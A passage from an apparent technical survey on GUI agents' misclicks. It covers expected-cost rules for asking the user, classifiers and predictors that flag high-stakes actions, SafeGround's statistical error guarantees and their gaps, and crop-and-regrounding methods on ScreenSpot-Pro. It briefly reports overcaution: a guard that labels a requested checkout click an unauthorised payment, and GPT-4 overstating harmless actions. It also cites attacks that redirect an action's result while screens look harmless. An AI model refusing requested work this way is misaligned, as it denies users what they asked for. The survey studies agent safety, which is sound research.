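With a 95% hit probability and a worst case of 500 minutes, the limit is 25 minutes. It falls below half a minute only if the hit probability is above 99.9%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the most confident tenth of EvoCUA-8B's clicks hit only 97.7% of the time. At that rate, the shortcut allows an unchecked click only if the worst control on the screen would do less than about 22 minutes of damage.

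Repeated predictions can show how often misses land on each element, but not precisely enough. If none of 3,000 independent predictions hit "Delete forever", the 95% upper limit on its probability would still be about 0.1%. Ten predictions are far too few, and even an unlimited number would not reveal an error the model makes every time.

ConClick, the training method that Zhang and colleagues developed after their study of wrong clicks, comes closer to a score for each element. It combines the model's attention over the screenshot into a score, S, for each candidate region. Training then raises the target's share of the total:

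share_j = exp(S_j) / Σ exp(S_k)

An agent could use these shares to see which other controls compete with the target. However, the shares measure the model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues use the scores for training and for choosing regions to look at again, not as hit probabilities. A developer would have to check the shares against labelled clicks before using them that way.

It is often easier to find out which element is under the click. Once the model has output a point, the click's location is fixed, so the 4% in the example expresses the agent's uncertainty about which element is there. On a web page, software can usually look up the element at that point in the page's code. If the element is "Delete forever" and the agent wanted "Archive", the software can block the click. When only a screenshot is available, the agent has to rely on a detector or a second look, either of which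 can be wrong.

### Recognising a high-stakes control

The simplest way to recognise a dangerous control is to look for words such as "delete", "send" and "pay" in its label. A match is a good reason to check, but the absence of such words is weak evidence of safety. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) similarly point out in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can still call a function that does something else.

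A general-purpose model can judge the whole screen instead of single words. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) tested this on phone apps in *From Interaction to Impact*. Twelve experts helped them build a taxonomy of an action's possible impacts, including its effects on other people and how easily the user can undo it. Fifteen participants then recorded actions they would not want an agent to perform alone, such as sending messages or changing account details. Annotators rated the impact of 209 usable recordings as minimal if they would let an agent proceed, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would insist on doing it themselves.

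The best of five models, a version of GPT-4 given screenshots, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, matched the human rating 58.4% of the time. That is a poor result, because annotators rated 49.3% of the recordings as moderate, so always answering "moderate" would have been right almost half the time. Only six of the 20 combinations of model and prompt beat that. The models also tended to overstate an action's effects. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty.

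A classifier trained for the task does much better. For WebGuard, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites, each marked on a screenshot with a box around the element. Human annotators assigned three levels:

- **Safe:** no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it.
- **Low:** minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
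- **High:** significant or irreversible effects, such as sending an email, posting a review or deleting an account.

Without special training, leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. After training on WebGuard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 76% of them, up from 20%, and its overall accuracy rose from 37% to 80%. The trained model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of website, and Zheng and colleagues consider it too unreliable for high-stakes use. Newer models may do better without training, so a developer should test them before paying to train one.

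A 76% detection rate would leave much of the danger in the "Archive" example. If the classifier missed 24% of buttons like "Delete forever" and the agent treated them as harmless, the average expected damage would be 24% × 20, or 4.8 minutes per click, almost ten times the time lost to a question. "Delete forever" is probably easier to recognise than most dangerous buttons, but recognition errors can matter as much as errors in the confidence score. To guard against misclicks, the classifier also has to judge the elements next to the one the agent intends to click.

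Another option is to list the dangerous action types in advance. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should define what counts as high-impact, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the wording of a request. They tested rules that block an action when information, verification or permission is missing. In 144 scenarios with seven model families, the rules blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and kept 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios usable.

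*WebOperator* (2025), a method for exploring websites, uses a short list to sort actions by what they change. It treats scrolling, opening menus and ticking boxes as safe because they change only temporary state, and treats submitting a form or changing stored data as destructive. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because some settings pages save a change as soon as the user ticks a box.

Waghmare and Sufi built a larger list of 536 tools that agents can call, sorted into five classes by how well the user could recover. One of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the list, 67 were more severe and only six were less severe. The review was not independent, but it suggests that a list can easily overstate how well actions can be undone. Caution also means interrupting the user. In recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs, agents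 following Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have asked the user 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

These lists work best for tool calls, which software can look up by name. A click has only coordinates, so the agent must identify the element before it can check a list.

The most flexible method is to predict what will happen after the click. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe in words what a proposed action would do, given a phone screenshot, and to label the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label stops the agent. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, SeerGuard cut a penalty score from 0.347 to 0.135. The score penalises harmful actions more than needless refusals. The tested system also used a filter to reject malicious requests at the start, so the result doesn't isolate how well the model judges individual actions.

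One of SeerGuard's training examples shows how such a system can become too cautious. The task is to buy a white T-shirt, and the agent clicks the checkout button. The click is labelled unsafe as an unauthorised payment, although the user asked for the purchase and the click only opens the payment page. *SafePred* (2026) uses a more specific check, in which a model predicts the changes on the screen and then considers whether the action could lead to irreversible changes, such as closing a document without saving.

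Neither method protects against a misclick if the predictor receives only the agent's intention. Given "click Archive", it will correctly predict a harmless result even when the pointer is on "Delete forever". The predictor must either receive the exact click point or make a separate prediction for each element the click might hit. Its predictions can still be wrong. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) warns that such errors can mislead the agent, and recommends that users confirm sensitive operations.

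InferAct, from *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024), detects actions that don't match the user's request. In tests on online shopping, question answering and simulated household tasks, it alerted a simulated user to suspicious actions. With yes-or-no feedback, agents' success rates averaged 3.5% lower than when the user checked every task, but the user had to step in up to 50% less often. InferAct helps catch wrong choices, but its mismatch score doesn't measure how much damage an action would do, so it can't replace the other methods.

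### Unlabelled, misleading and context-dependent controls

An unlabelled icon might archive a message or permanently delete it. Suppose the agent has a 4% chance of hitting such an icon, the icon has probability q of deleting permanently, and a permanent deletion does 500 minutes of damage. The expected loss is 4% × q × 500 minutes, which exceeds the half minute lost to asking a question when q is above 2.5%, so even a slight suspicion that the icon deletes permanently justifies asking.

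Waghmare and Sufi put any tool they can't classify in the most severe class. If an agent treated icons this way, it would ask about almost every toolbar. On a desktop, the agent can often hover over the planned position until the program shows the icon's name. This takes a second or two, and the name belongs to the element that the click would hit. Hovering doesn't work on touch screens or in programs that show no names.

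The risk of clicking a "Continue" button that makes a payment is harder to judge because the button's wording is misleading. The rest of the screen may help, for instance if it shows a total and a saved card. But even people can't always tell beforehand what a click will do. Zheng and colleagues let their annotators revise a risk label after performing an action because some consequences only became apparent then.

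*Don't Click That* (2026) trains a model to judge clicks on deliberately deceptive pages. The training data for each of these pages include a click on the right element, a click on the deceptive one and random clicks elsewhere. Approving a deceptive click counts as a worse error than flagging a legitimate one, which is sensible for a yes-or-no filter. But if a developer then multiplied the model's output by the damage a wrong click would do, the harm could be counted twice.

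*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) cites attacks that redirect the result of an action while every screen looks harmless. Its method compares the predicted result with what actually happened, so it can expose such an attack, but too late to stop a payment.

The same button can also do more damage in some situations than in others. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues give as examples a message that the sender can retract for only two minutes and an order that is easy to cancel until it ships. Their annotators often disagreed about such cases. The first two annotators gave the same answer on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, so even a perfect model could not always agree with both.

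Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully undoing an action: a complete record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. A delivered email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it. Restoring a file from a backup may not be enough either, because in their tests this also erased edits that someone had made after the agent's change.

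An agent often can't verify these conditions from a screenshot, but it can include the uncertainty in its estimate. If there is a 90% chance that a backup makes a deletion harmless and a 10% chance that the deletion does 500 minutes of damage, the expected damage from the deletion is 50 minutes. If a click has a 4% chance of hitting "Delete forever", the expected damage from the click is 2 minutes, so the agent should still ask.

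## Setting a threshold with an error guarantee

The expected-cost rule can require a very low chance of harm, such as 0.1% for the "Archive" click, but it doesn't specify which threshold achieves this. A developer can test thresholds on labelled clicks, but a good result may be luck. An agent that misses 5% of its targets still has a 36% chance of hitting 20 in a row. SafeGround, the method by Wang and colleagues that measures how far a model's repeated predictions scatter, accounts for such luck when it sets a threshold.

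### From labelled clicks to a threshold

SafeGround needs calibration data, which are labelled screenshots the developer keeps separate from the training and test data. The model predicts a click on each screenshot, and the software records the click's uncertainty and whether it hit the target. SafeGround then tries each recorded uncertainty as a threshold. It accepts every click whose uncertainty is at or below the threshold, and counts the accepted clicks, n, and the misses among them, X.

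The observed error rate, X/n, may be lower than the real one by chance. SafeGround therefore computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, using a method from 1934. The bound is the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce so few misses:

bound = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ X) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of misses in n independent clicks that each miss with probability R. The developer chooses δ, the tolerated chance that the bound is too low. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.05, which gives a 95% bound. SafeGround keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the risk level, so that the agent holds back as few clicks as possible.

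Suppose the risk level is 10% and the developer tries four thresholds:

| Uncertainty threshold | Accepted clicks | Misses | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 0.15 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 9.1% |
| 0.30 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
| 0.45 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 12.6% |

SafeGround would choose a threshold of 0.30. A threshold of 0.45 fails even though its observed error rate is below 10%. A threshold of 0.05 also fails, despite having no misses, because 20 clicks are too few to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

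If every threshold fails, SafeGround reports that the risk level is unattainable. This is useful because the developer finds out before the agent clicks anything.

### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability inside another probability:

P( P(miss | u ≤ τ) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here u is the click's uncertainty, τ is the chosen threshold and α is the risk level. The inner probability is the long-run error rate among accepted clicks. The outer probability is the chance that calibration produces a threshold that keeps this rate at or below α. With δ at 0.05, up to 5% of calibration sets may produce a threshold that is too loose, and the developer can't tell from the data when this has happened. If a company calibrates twenty agents on separate data, up to one of them, on average, may exceed its limit.

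Even when the threshold is sound, the guarantee doesn't cap the number of misses in any particular batch. At a real error rate of 1%, an agent that executes 100 clicks has a 63% chance of at least one miss. Wang and colleagues promise on their project page that SafeGround keeps executed actions "strictly within that limit", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

The agent must also choose its clicks the same way it did during calibration. If a developer calibrates on random predictions, as in SafeGround's tests, but the agent then executes the greedy one, the guarantee doesn't apply, although the real error rate may well be lower.

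### How many labelled clicks it takes

When no accepted click misses, the bound has a simple form. Clicks that each miss with probability R would all hit with probability (1 − R)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To certify an error rate of at most 1%, n must be large enough that 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which first happens at 299 clicks. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. A single miss raises both numbers by more than half:

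| Risk level | Accepted clicks needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Only accepted clicks count towards these totals. If the threshold accepts a tenth of all clicks, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes about 2,990 labelled clicks, and certifying at most 0.1% takes about 29,950.

ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items. Even if a model hit every target and the threshold accepted every click, a developer could not certify an error rate below 0.19%. Real models do far worse. The most confident tenth of EvoCUA-8B's clicks, as ranked by the digit-based score PACE, hit the target 97.7% of the time, or about four misses in 158 clicks. The upper bound on the error rate for those clicks is 5.7%, so a developer could not certify even a 5% limit.

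### Results on ScreenSpot-Pro

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround in a cascade, where a small grounding model handled the clicks that met the threshold and passed the rest to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They calibrated on 20% of ScreenSpot-Pro (about 316 items) and tested on the other 1,265. The table shows the share of all test targets that each cascade hit at three of the five reported risk levels. Gemini alone hit 53.28%.

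| Small model | Small model alone | Risk level 0.34 | Risk level 0.42 | Risk level 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 58.66% | 55.73% | 52.41% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45% | 53.44% | 52.02% | 47.35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 53.68% | 53.04% | 47.91% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69% | 55.18% | 53.60% | 49.17% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79% | 55.18% | 53.99% | 50.67% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | Unattainable | Unattainable | 49.96% |

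The lowest reported risk level is 0.34, which allows about one in three executed clicks to be wrong. GTA1-7B failed to meet the 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42 levels. Even a valid guarantee at these levels is far too loose to be useful for a payment button.

The main obstacle at this level is the uncertainty score, not a shortage of data. Holo1.5-7B would hit roughly 166 of the 316 calibration targets, and with a perfect uncertainty score, SafeGround could accept exactly those clicks and certify an error rate of 1.8%. But Wang and colleagues explain that some wrong predictions have low uncertainty, so a threshold can't separate them from correct ones. For example, when all ten predictions land on the same spot on a wrong button, the click gets the same lowest uncertainty as the most certain correct clicks, so any threshold that accepts those accepts it too.

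The best cascade hit 68 more of the 1,265 targets than Gemini alone, a gain of 5.38 percentage points. Both systems use Gemini's answer on the clicks passed on to it, so the gain must come from the clicks accepted from Holo1.5-7B, which was more accurate than Gemini on those. With the other five small models, the best results ranged from 0.16 points below Gemini alone to 1.90 points above, differences that chance could explain. In Wang and colleagues' table, the cascade beat Gemini in 11 of the 27 attainable combinations, tied in one and lost in 15, although they say that it consistently beat both Gemini and the small models across a wide range of risk levels.

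The prompt may also have lowered Gemini's accuracy by requiring coordinates in pixels and explicitly ruling out the 0-to-1,000 scale that Google's documentation uses for boxes. If it did, the comparison makes the cascade look better than it should. With a stronger model in Gemini's place, a cascade at these risk levels could easily be less accurate than that model alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra hits 92.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets, so a small model that is wrong on a third of the clicks it accepts would probably do worse on those clicks than Astra would.

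The guarantee covers only the clicks that the small model keeps, though a user who sees a "34% risk level" might reasonably assume that it covers everything the agent does. At a risk level of 0.34, the Holo1.5-7B cascade missed 41.3% of all targets. If the accepted clicks missed at most 34% of the time, as intended, then the clicks passed to Gemini must have missed more than 41.3% of the time. To cover those clicks, a developer would have to compute an uncertainty score for Gemini and calibrate a second threshold. That threshold should be calibrated on clicks that the small model passed on, because these are likely to be harder than average.

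### The problem of trying many thresholds

A Clopper–Pearson bound has at least a 95% chance of being right for one threshold chosen in advance. SafeGround tests as many thresholds as there are calibration clicks and keeps the loosest one that passes, so there are many chances for a threshold with too high an error rate to pass by luck.

Trying several thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes. Suppose an uncertainty score is useless and the real error rate is just above 10% at every threshold, so that none should pass at a risk level of 10%. A threshold that accepts 29 clicks passes only if all of them hit, which has a probability of 4.7%. The developer also tries a threshold that accepts 46 clicks, which passes with at most one miss, and another that accepts 61, which passes with at most two. The chance that at least one of the three passes is 9.0%, so the confidence is 91% instead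 of the promised 95%.

The inflation would be much greater if each threshold had its own independent data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass as 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ for k thresholds, which is 64% for twenty thresholds at a δ of 0.05. SafeGround's thresholds share most of their clicks, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the formula overstates their chance of at least one false pass.

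SafeGround builds on *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the risk level. A threshold passes if the test rejects that hypothesis. When each prediction is either right or wrong, this is equivalent to checking the Clopper–Pearson bound. The method also limits to δ the chance that even one threshold passes wrongly, so the developer can choose freely among those that pass, even by looking at the same data again.

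The simplest way to achieve this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. The correction requires more data. With 100 thresholds, certifying a 1% error rate without any misses takes 757 accepted clicks instead of 299. In the example with four thresholds, each would have to pass at a δ of 0.0125, and none would. The threshold of 0.30 comes closest, but a real error rate of 10% would produce four or fewer misses in 100 clicks about 2.4% of the time, which is above the 1.25% limit.

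Fixed-sequence testing is usually better. The developer puts the thresholds in order before looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This needs no further correction, because a false pass requires the first bad threshold in the sequence to pass, which has probability at most δ. In the example, a developer who started with 0.30 and continued to 0.45 would reject 0.45 and keep 0.30, the same answer as SafeGround's. Starting from the strictest threshold, 0.05, would end the test immediately, because that threshold fails for lack of data. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their method to a photo classifier that could abstain, they excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples. They also had 5,000 calibration examples for a 15% limit, about sixteen times as many as SafeGround's cascade test.

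SafeGround's February 2026 preprint uses neither correction. Its algorithm tests every threshold at the full δ and continues after a failure, but its proof covers only a single given threshold. In the abstract of the later ICML 2026 version, Wang and colleagues again describe the error control as statistically guaranteed and mention no correction, though abstracts rarely include that much detail.

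The practical effect is probably small with a good uncertainty score. The error rate normally rises as the threshold loosens, so only thresholds slightly beyond the correct one have much chance of passing by luck. The published results don't settle this. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the risk level for every model. But the guarantee limits how often a split exceeds that level, and the average can stay below it even if one split in six exceeds it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show the whole distribution over splits for their own tests. In one test with δ set to 0.10, the error exceeded its limit in 10% of splits, as designed.

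A developer can avoid the problem without special statistics by choosing a threshold on half of the labelled clicks and testing only that threshold on the other half. Only the second half then counts towards the 299 or 2,995 clicks.

### When real use differs from calibration

The guarantee assumes that calibration clicks and future clicks are independent draws from the same source, so it doesn't hold under any choice of bound if the agent meets different kinds of screens from those in the calibration data. Wang and colleagues varied the share of data used for calibration and found that the error rate stayed below the limit, but they took every split from ScreenSpot-Pro, so they didn't test what happens when the software changes.

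After such a change, a threshold could fail badly if its score barely changes with difficulty, as with MAI-UI-8B's average token probability. On ordinary screens, the model misses so rarely that even a threshold accepting every click would meet a 10% risk level. In professional software, the same threshold would accept nearly every click, and about half of them would miss. A new model version or screen resolution could also invalidate the calibration.

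Some dangerous clicks are missing from the calibration data. In ScreenSpot-Pro, the target is always on the screen, so a threshold calibrated on it has no guarantee for instructions whose target is absent. The benchmark also treats each instruction as correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that accurately clicks a button the user didn't want.

Independence is also easy to violate. If a developer collects 299 clicks from a few recordings of the same dialog box, the model may get all of them right for the same reason, so they provide little more evidence than one click. It is better to spread the labelled clicks over many applications and layouts, in roughly the proportions the agent will encounter.

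Angelopoulos and colleagues cite several methods for handling differences between calibration data and real use, but these require some knowledge of how the two differ. A simpler precaution is for the developer to keep labeling random samples of the clicks the agent has executed and recomputing the bound. A sample of 299 clicks with no misses would support a 1% limit on the miss rate for the current mix of screens, but for payments this check comes after the money has left the account.

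### A separate limit for high-stakes controls

Even a valid guarantee only limits the average error rate over all accepted clicks, and most clicks are harmless. Suppose an agent executes 1,000 clicks, of which 20 are on or next to high-stakes controls. At a risk level α of 1%, it may miss ten times. All ten misses could be among those 20 clicks, so the agent could get half of them wrong and still meet its limit. In general, if a group makes up a share s of the accepted clicks, its error rate can be as high as α/s.

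Nothing suggests that real agents are this unlucky, but there is reason to expect some difference in error rate between high-stakes and ordinary clicks, because delete buttons are often small icons in crowded toolbars, while many ordinary targets are large fields or menu items. Nobody appears to have measured how SafeGround's error rate varies with the stakes, and it can't be measured from ScreenSpot-Pro's labels.

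Lowering the overall risk level is a very inefficient way to protect a small high-stakes group. If the group makes up 2% of accepted clicks, ensuring an error rate of at most 0.1% within it would require an overall limit of 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 accepted clicks without a miss. Calibrating on the high-stakes group alone takes 2,995 accepted clicks from that group without a miss. The agent would then use a strict threshold for that group and a looser one elsewhere, so it would also ask the user fewer needless questions about harmless clicks.

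The developer has to define the group by what the software can detect before the click. The group should include clicks aimed at or near a dangerous control, since a click on "Archive" can hit "Delete forever" next to it. The calibration data must then contain thousands of varied screens with such clicks. No agent has to delete or buy anything to produce this data, because the software only compares predicted points with labelled boxes. WebGuard, with its 4,939 labelled web actions, is a natural starting point. But only some of its actions are high-risk, and even if all of them were, the threshold would have to accept 61% of the clicks, without a miss, to certify a 0.1% error rate.

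Separate thresholds for delete, send and pay controls would require even more data. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all three limits hold at once, dividing δ by three raises the requirement from 2,995 to 4,093 accepted clicks for each type, or more than 12,000 in total.

The developer could also count only the misses that activate a dangerous control, which fits the expected-cost rule better than counting every miss. Certification would still take 2,995 clicks with no counted errors, but such a run would be much more likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a test for losses of any size up to a fixed maximum, so the developer could instead limit the average damage per click. If the worst loss is 500 minutes of the user's time and the limit is half a minute, the average loss must be at most 0.1% of the maximum. Certifying this also takes 2,995 accepted clicks if none of them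 causes damage.

All of these limits depend on recognising which clicks are high-stakes. The best classifier trained on WebGuard caught 76% of high-risk actions, so about a quarter would fall under the looser threshold for ordinary clicks. A developer can reduce that share by putting every doubtful screen in the high-stakes group, both during calibration and in use, but the agent will then hold back more clicks.

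## Zooming in and locating the target again

A strict threshold blocks many clicks that would have hit their targets, and few users want to answer a question about each one. Before asking, the agent can crop the screenshot around the doubtful click, enlarge the crop and predict the click again. This second prediction, or re-grounding, has raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by ten percentage points or more for many models. But it also moves some correct clicks off their targets, which matters near a button like "Pay now".

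### Why a crop helps

A 40-pixel-wide icon shrinks to about 16 pixels when the model receives a whole 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot. If the software instead crops a region 1,024 pixels wide and enlarges it to 1,568 pixels, the icon is 61 pixels wide. Enlarging the crop adds no detail, but it keeps detail that shrinking the whole screen would have destroyed.

With a crop, the same relative error also puts the click closer to the target. If a prediction is off by 2% of the image's width, the click lands 77 pixels from the intended point when the model is given the full screenshot, but only 20 pixels away when it is given the crop. The crop also leaves out most of the other elements the model could pick by mistake.

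The software then has to convert the second prediction back to a position on the screen. If the model answers in fractions of the crop's width and height (x̂ and ŷ), the formula is:

x = x₀ + x̂ × w

y = y₀ + ŷ × h

Here (x₀, y₀) is the crop's top-left corner on the screen, and w and h are its width and height in screen pixels before enlargement.

Suppose the first prediction is at (2,381, 886) and the software cuts out a 1,024-pixel square centred there, with its top-left corner at (1,869, 374). If the second prediction is (0.55, 0.48), measured as fractions of the square's width and height, the new click is at x = 1,869 + 0.55 × 1,024 = 2,432 and y = 374 + 0.48 × 1,024 = 866. The click has moved 51 pixels right and 20 up, which is enough to reach another button in a crowded toolbar.

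A mistake in this conversion can cause a misclick. If the model answers in pixels of the enlarged image and the software adds them to the corner without scaling them down, the click in this example lands about 300 pixels too far right. Such errors can build up over repeated crops. To prevent this, *Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines every crop in the coordinates of the original screenshot.

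### Methods that always zoom

When Li and colleagues released ScreenSpot-Pro, they also tested three simple ways to zoom, all with the model OS-Atlas-7B:

| Method | What it crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No zoom | Nothing | 18.9% |
| Iterative zooming | The quarter of the image that contains the prediction, over three rounds | 31.0% |
| Iterative narrowing | Half the width and height, centred on the prediction, over three rounds | 31.9% |
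| ReGround | One square of fixed size, centred on the prediction | 40.2% |

A weakness of iterative zooming is that the borders between the quarters run through the middle of the image, so they can cut a target in two or separate it from a prediction a few pixels away.

ReGround's lead depends on a well-chosen crop size. It reached 40.2% with a 1,024-pixel square but only 25.1% with a 512-pixel square, which is worse than either of the repeated methods. Another model, UGround, did best at 768 pixels. Li and colleagues compared these sizes on the benchmark itself and did not tune the repeated methods in a similar way, so the table somewhat overstates ReGround's advantage.

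The paper's own method, ScreenSeekeR, uses a second model to decide where to look. GPT-4o proposes areas that probably contain the target, based on how programs usually arrange their controls, and OS-Atlas-7B searches inside them. This reached 48.1% accuracy, although GPT-4o hit only 0.8% of the targets when it had to output the click itself. A model can therefore be useful for predicting which area contains a button even if it is poor at giving the exact click position.

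*DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches each screenshot twice, once for text and once for icons, because models tend to pick text even when it is the wrong target. In one example, the instruction contains the word "edit" and the model clicks a label reading "Edit" instead of the correct icon. Each search crops to half the width and height, up to seven times, and the model then chooses between the two results. This raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 18.9% to 49.7%. Most of the gain came from zooming. In a separate test that started from 18.4%, zooming alone raised the score to 45.7%, while only separating text from icons raised it to 26.1%.

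DiMo-GUI stops early if two successive predictions are less than a sixth of the image's diagonal apart. On a 3,840 by 2,160 screen, that is 734 pixels. The first crop is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and centred on the first prediction, so even a random point inside it would pass the test about 69% of the time. The test saves computation, but passing it gives almost no evidence that the click is right.

ZoomClick, a method by Jiang and colleagues, first makes five predictions, one on the full screenshot and one on each quarter of it. If the quarter prediction closest to the full-screen prediction is within a set distance of it, ZoomClick starts zooming from that quarter prediction, because the model made it with a clearer view. Otherwise it starts from the full-screen prediction. It then crops more tightly around each new prediction until the crop reaches a minimum size or the number of steps reaches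 a maximum. On ScreenSpot-Pro, ZoomClick raised UI-Venus-72B's accuracy from 61.4% to 73.1%. It raised UI-Venus-7B's from 50.3% to 65.7%, which is higher than the 72B model's accuracy without zooming.

The best minimum crop size again depended on the model, so a developer can't copy it from one model to another. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, improved from 65.2% with no minimum to 72.3% with a minimum of 1,024 pixels. UI-Venus-7B, which specialises in interfaces, did better with a minimum of 384 pixels (65.7%) than with 1,024 (63.3%).

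### Zooming in only some cases

Zooming in every time can lower scores on easy screens. In *AdaZoom-GUI*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to output a click and a box around the target. Their method zooms in only if the box is small, with one side shorter than a set limit and the other shorter than a second, larger limit. On ScreenSpot-v2, an easy benchmark, the model scored 0.943 without zooming, 0.916 when it always zoomed and 0.945 with the size rule.

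By those figures, always zooming lost about 34 hits out of 1,272. The size rule gained about three over no zooming, which could easily be chance. The rule is useful because it avoids the loss on easy screens and still helps on hard ones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it raised accuracy from 61.6% to 70.6%. Having a far larger model rewrite each instruction as a detailed description of the target raised accuracy further, to 76.8%.

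However, the size of the predicted box is a poor indicator of whether a click is dangerous. If the model mistakes a large "Pay now" button for the target, the predicted box is also large, so AdaZoom-GUI accepts the click without zooming in to locate the target again.

In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another loss when they ran DiMo-GUI on ScreenSpot-v2, with accuracy falling from 81.8% to 77.2%. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain on the same benchmark, from 82.5% to 85.7% with OS-Atlas-7B. Tang and colleagues don't name the model in their test, so a difference in models or settings may explain the conflict. They also describe an earlier method, RegionFocus, that zooms in only after an action has failed, which is too late for a payment.

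### UI-Zoomer step by step

UI-Zoomer uses the model's own uncertainty to decide whether to zoom and how large the crop should be. It works with models that output boxes:

1. The model predicts eight boxes on the full screenshot at a temperature of 0.9.
2. The software measures how well the boxes agree. For each pair, it divides the area they share by the total area they cover, then averages the results over all pairs.
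3. It computes the token confidence of each prediction, here the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and averages the eight values.
4. It adds the agreement and the average confidence. If the sum is above a threshold, it clicks the centre of the box that overlaps with the most others.
5. Otherwise, it discards the two boxes farthest from the median centre and uses the other six to set the crop.
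6. The model makes one prediction on the enlarged crop at a temperature of zero, and the software maps it back to the screen.

The size of the crop depends on how far apart the boxes are and how large they are. In each direction, the software computes:

σ² = variance of the box centres + average of (box length / 4)²

The crop is a square centred on the average of the six box centres. Its side is the largest of 2γσ_x, 2γσ_y and 512 pixels, where the scale factor γ is 2.5 for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro.

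Suppose the boxes are 40 pixels square and their centres have a standard deviation of 150 pixels horizontally and 40 vertically. Then σ_x is √(150² + 10²), or about 150.3, and the crop is about 752 pixels wide. If the horizontal deviation were 30 pixels, the vertical deviation would be larger and the formula would use it to give a width of about 206 pixels, so the 512-pixel minimum would apply. Box size hardly matters for icons this small, since it adds only 0.3 pixels to σ_x in the first case.

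With these settings, UI-Venus-7B rose from 50.0% to 61.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 94.0% to 94.9% on ScreenSpot-v2. Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and γ for each combination of model and benchmark, and compared thresholds on the benchmarks themselves, so the results are probably a little optimistic. That hardly matters for the 11.8-point gain on ScreenSpot-Pro, but the gain on ScreenSpot-v2 is about 11 clicks out of 1,272, which tuning or chance could explain.

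The effect of the threshold on ScreenSpot-Pro is surprising for a method designed to zoom selectively:

| Threshold | Clicks accepted without zooming | Hit rate of those clicks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53.9% | 70.7% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 82.8% | 61.5% |
| 1.0 | 2.9% | 93.5% | 61.8% |

At the chosen threshold of 1.0, UI-Zoomer zooms in on 97% of cases on hard screens, so it is close to a method that always zooms. It accepts the other 2.9% without zooming, which amounts to 46 clicks, and three of those missed. With so few clicks, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 16%, even before correcting for the several thresholds tried. UI-Zoomer's gate saves computation on easy screens, but it has not been a reliable test of whether a click is safe.

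Sizing the crop by uncertainty also added little. Accuracy was 61.80% with the adaptive crop and 61.35% with a fixed crop at a ratio of 0.3, a difference of seven clicks. ZoomClick, which zooms in every case, improved UI-Venus-7B by 15.4 points and UI-Venus-72B by 11.7, compared with 11.8 and 8.6 for UI-Zoomer. The two tests started from slightly different accuracies, so their set-ups were not identical, but nothing here suggests that the adaptive crop is better.

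The evidence that zooming itself helps is much stronger. In 41.8% of the cases, none of eight ordinary predictions by UI-Venus-7B hit the target, so even choosing perfectly among them would have reached only 58.2%. UI-Zoomer reached 61.8%, so with the crop the model must have hit some targets that all eight ordinary predictions missed.

### How zooming fails

To study when zooming helps and when it hurts, Jiang and colleagues ran UI-Venus-72B through four zoom steps on every ScreenSpot-Pro example. They sorted the examples into five groups, which they call GUIZoom-Bench. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. The first two groups make up 61.4% of the examples, which matches the model's accuracy without zooming.

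| First prediction | Later predictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | All hit | 928 |
| Hit | At least one missed | 42 |
| Missed | Found the target and stayed on it | 217 |
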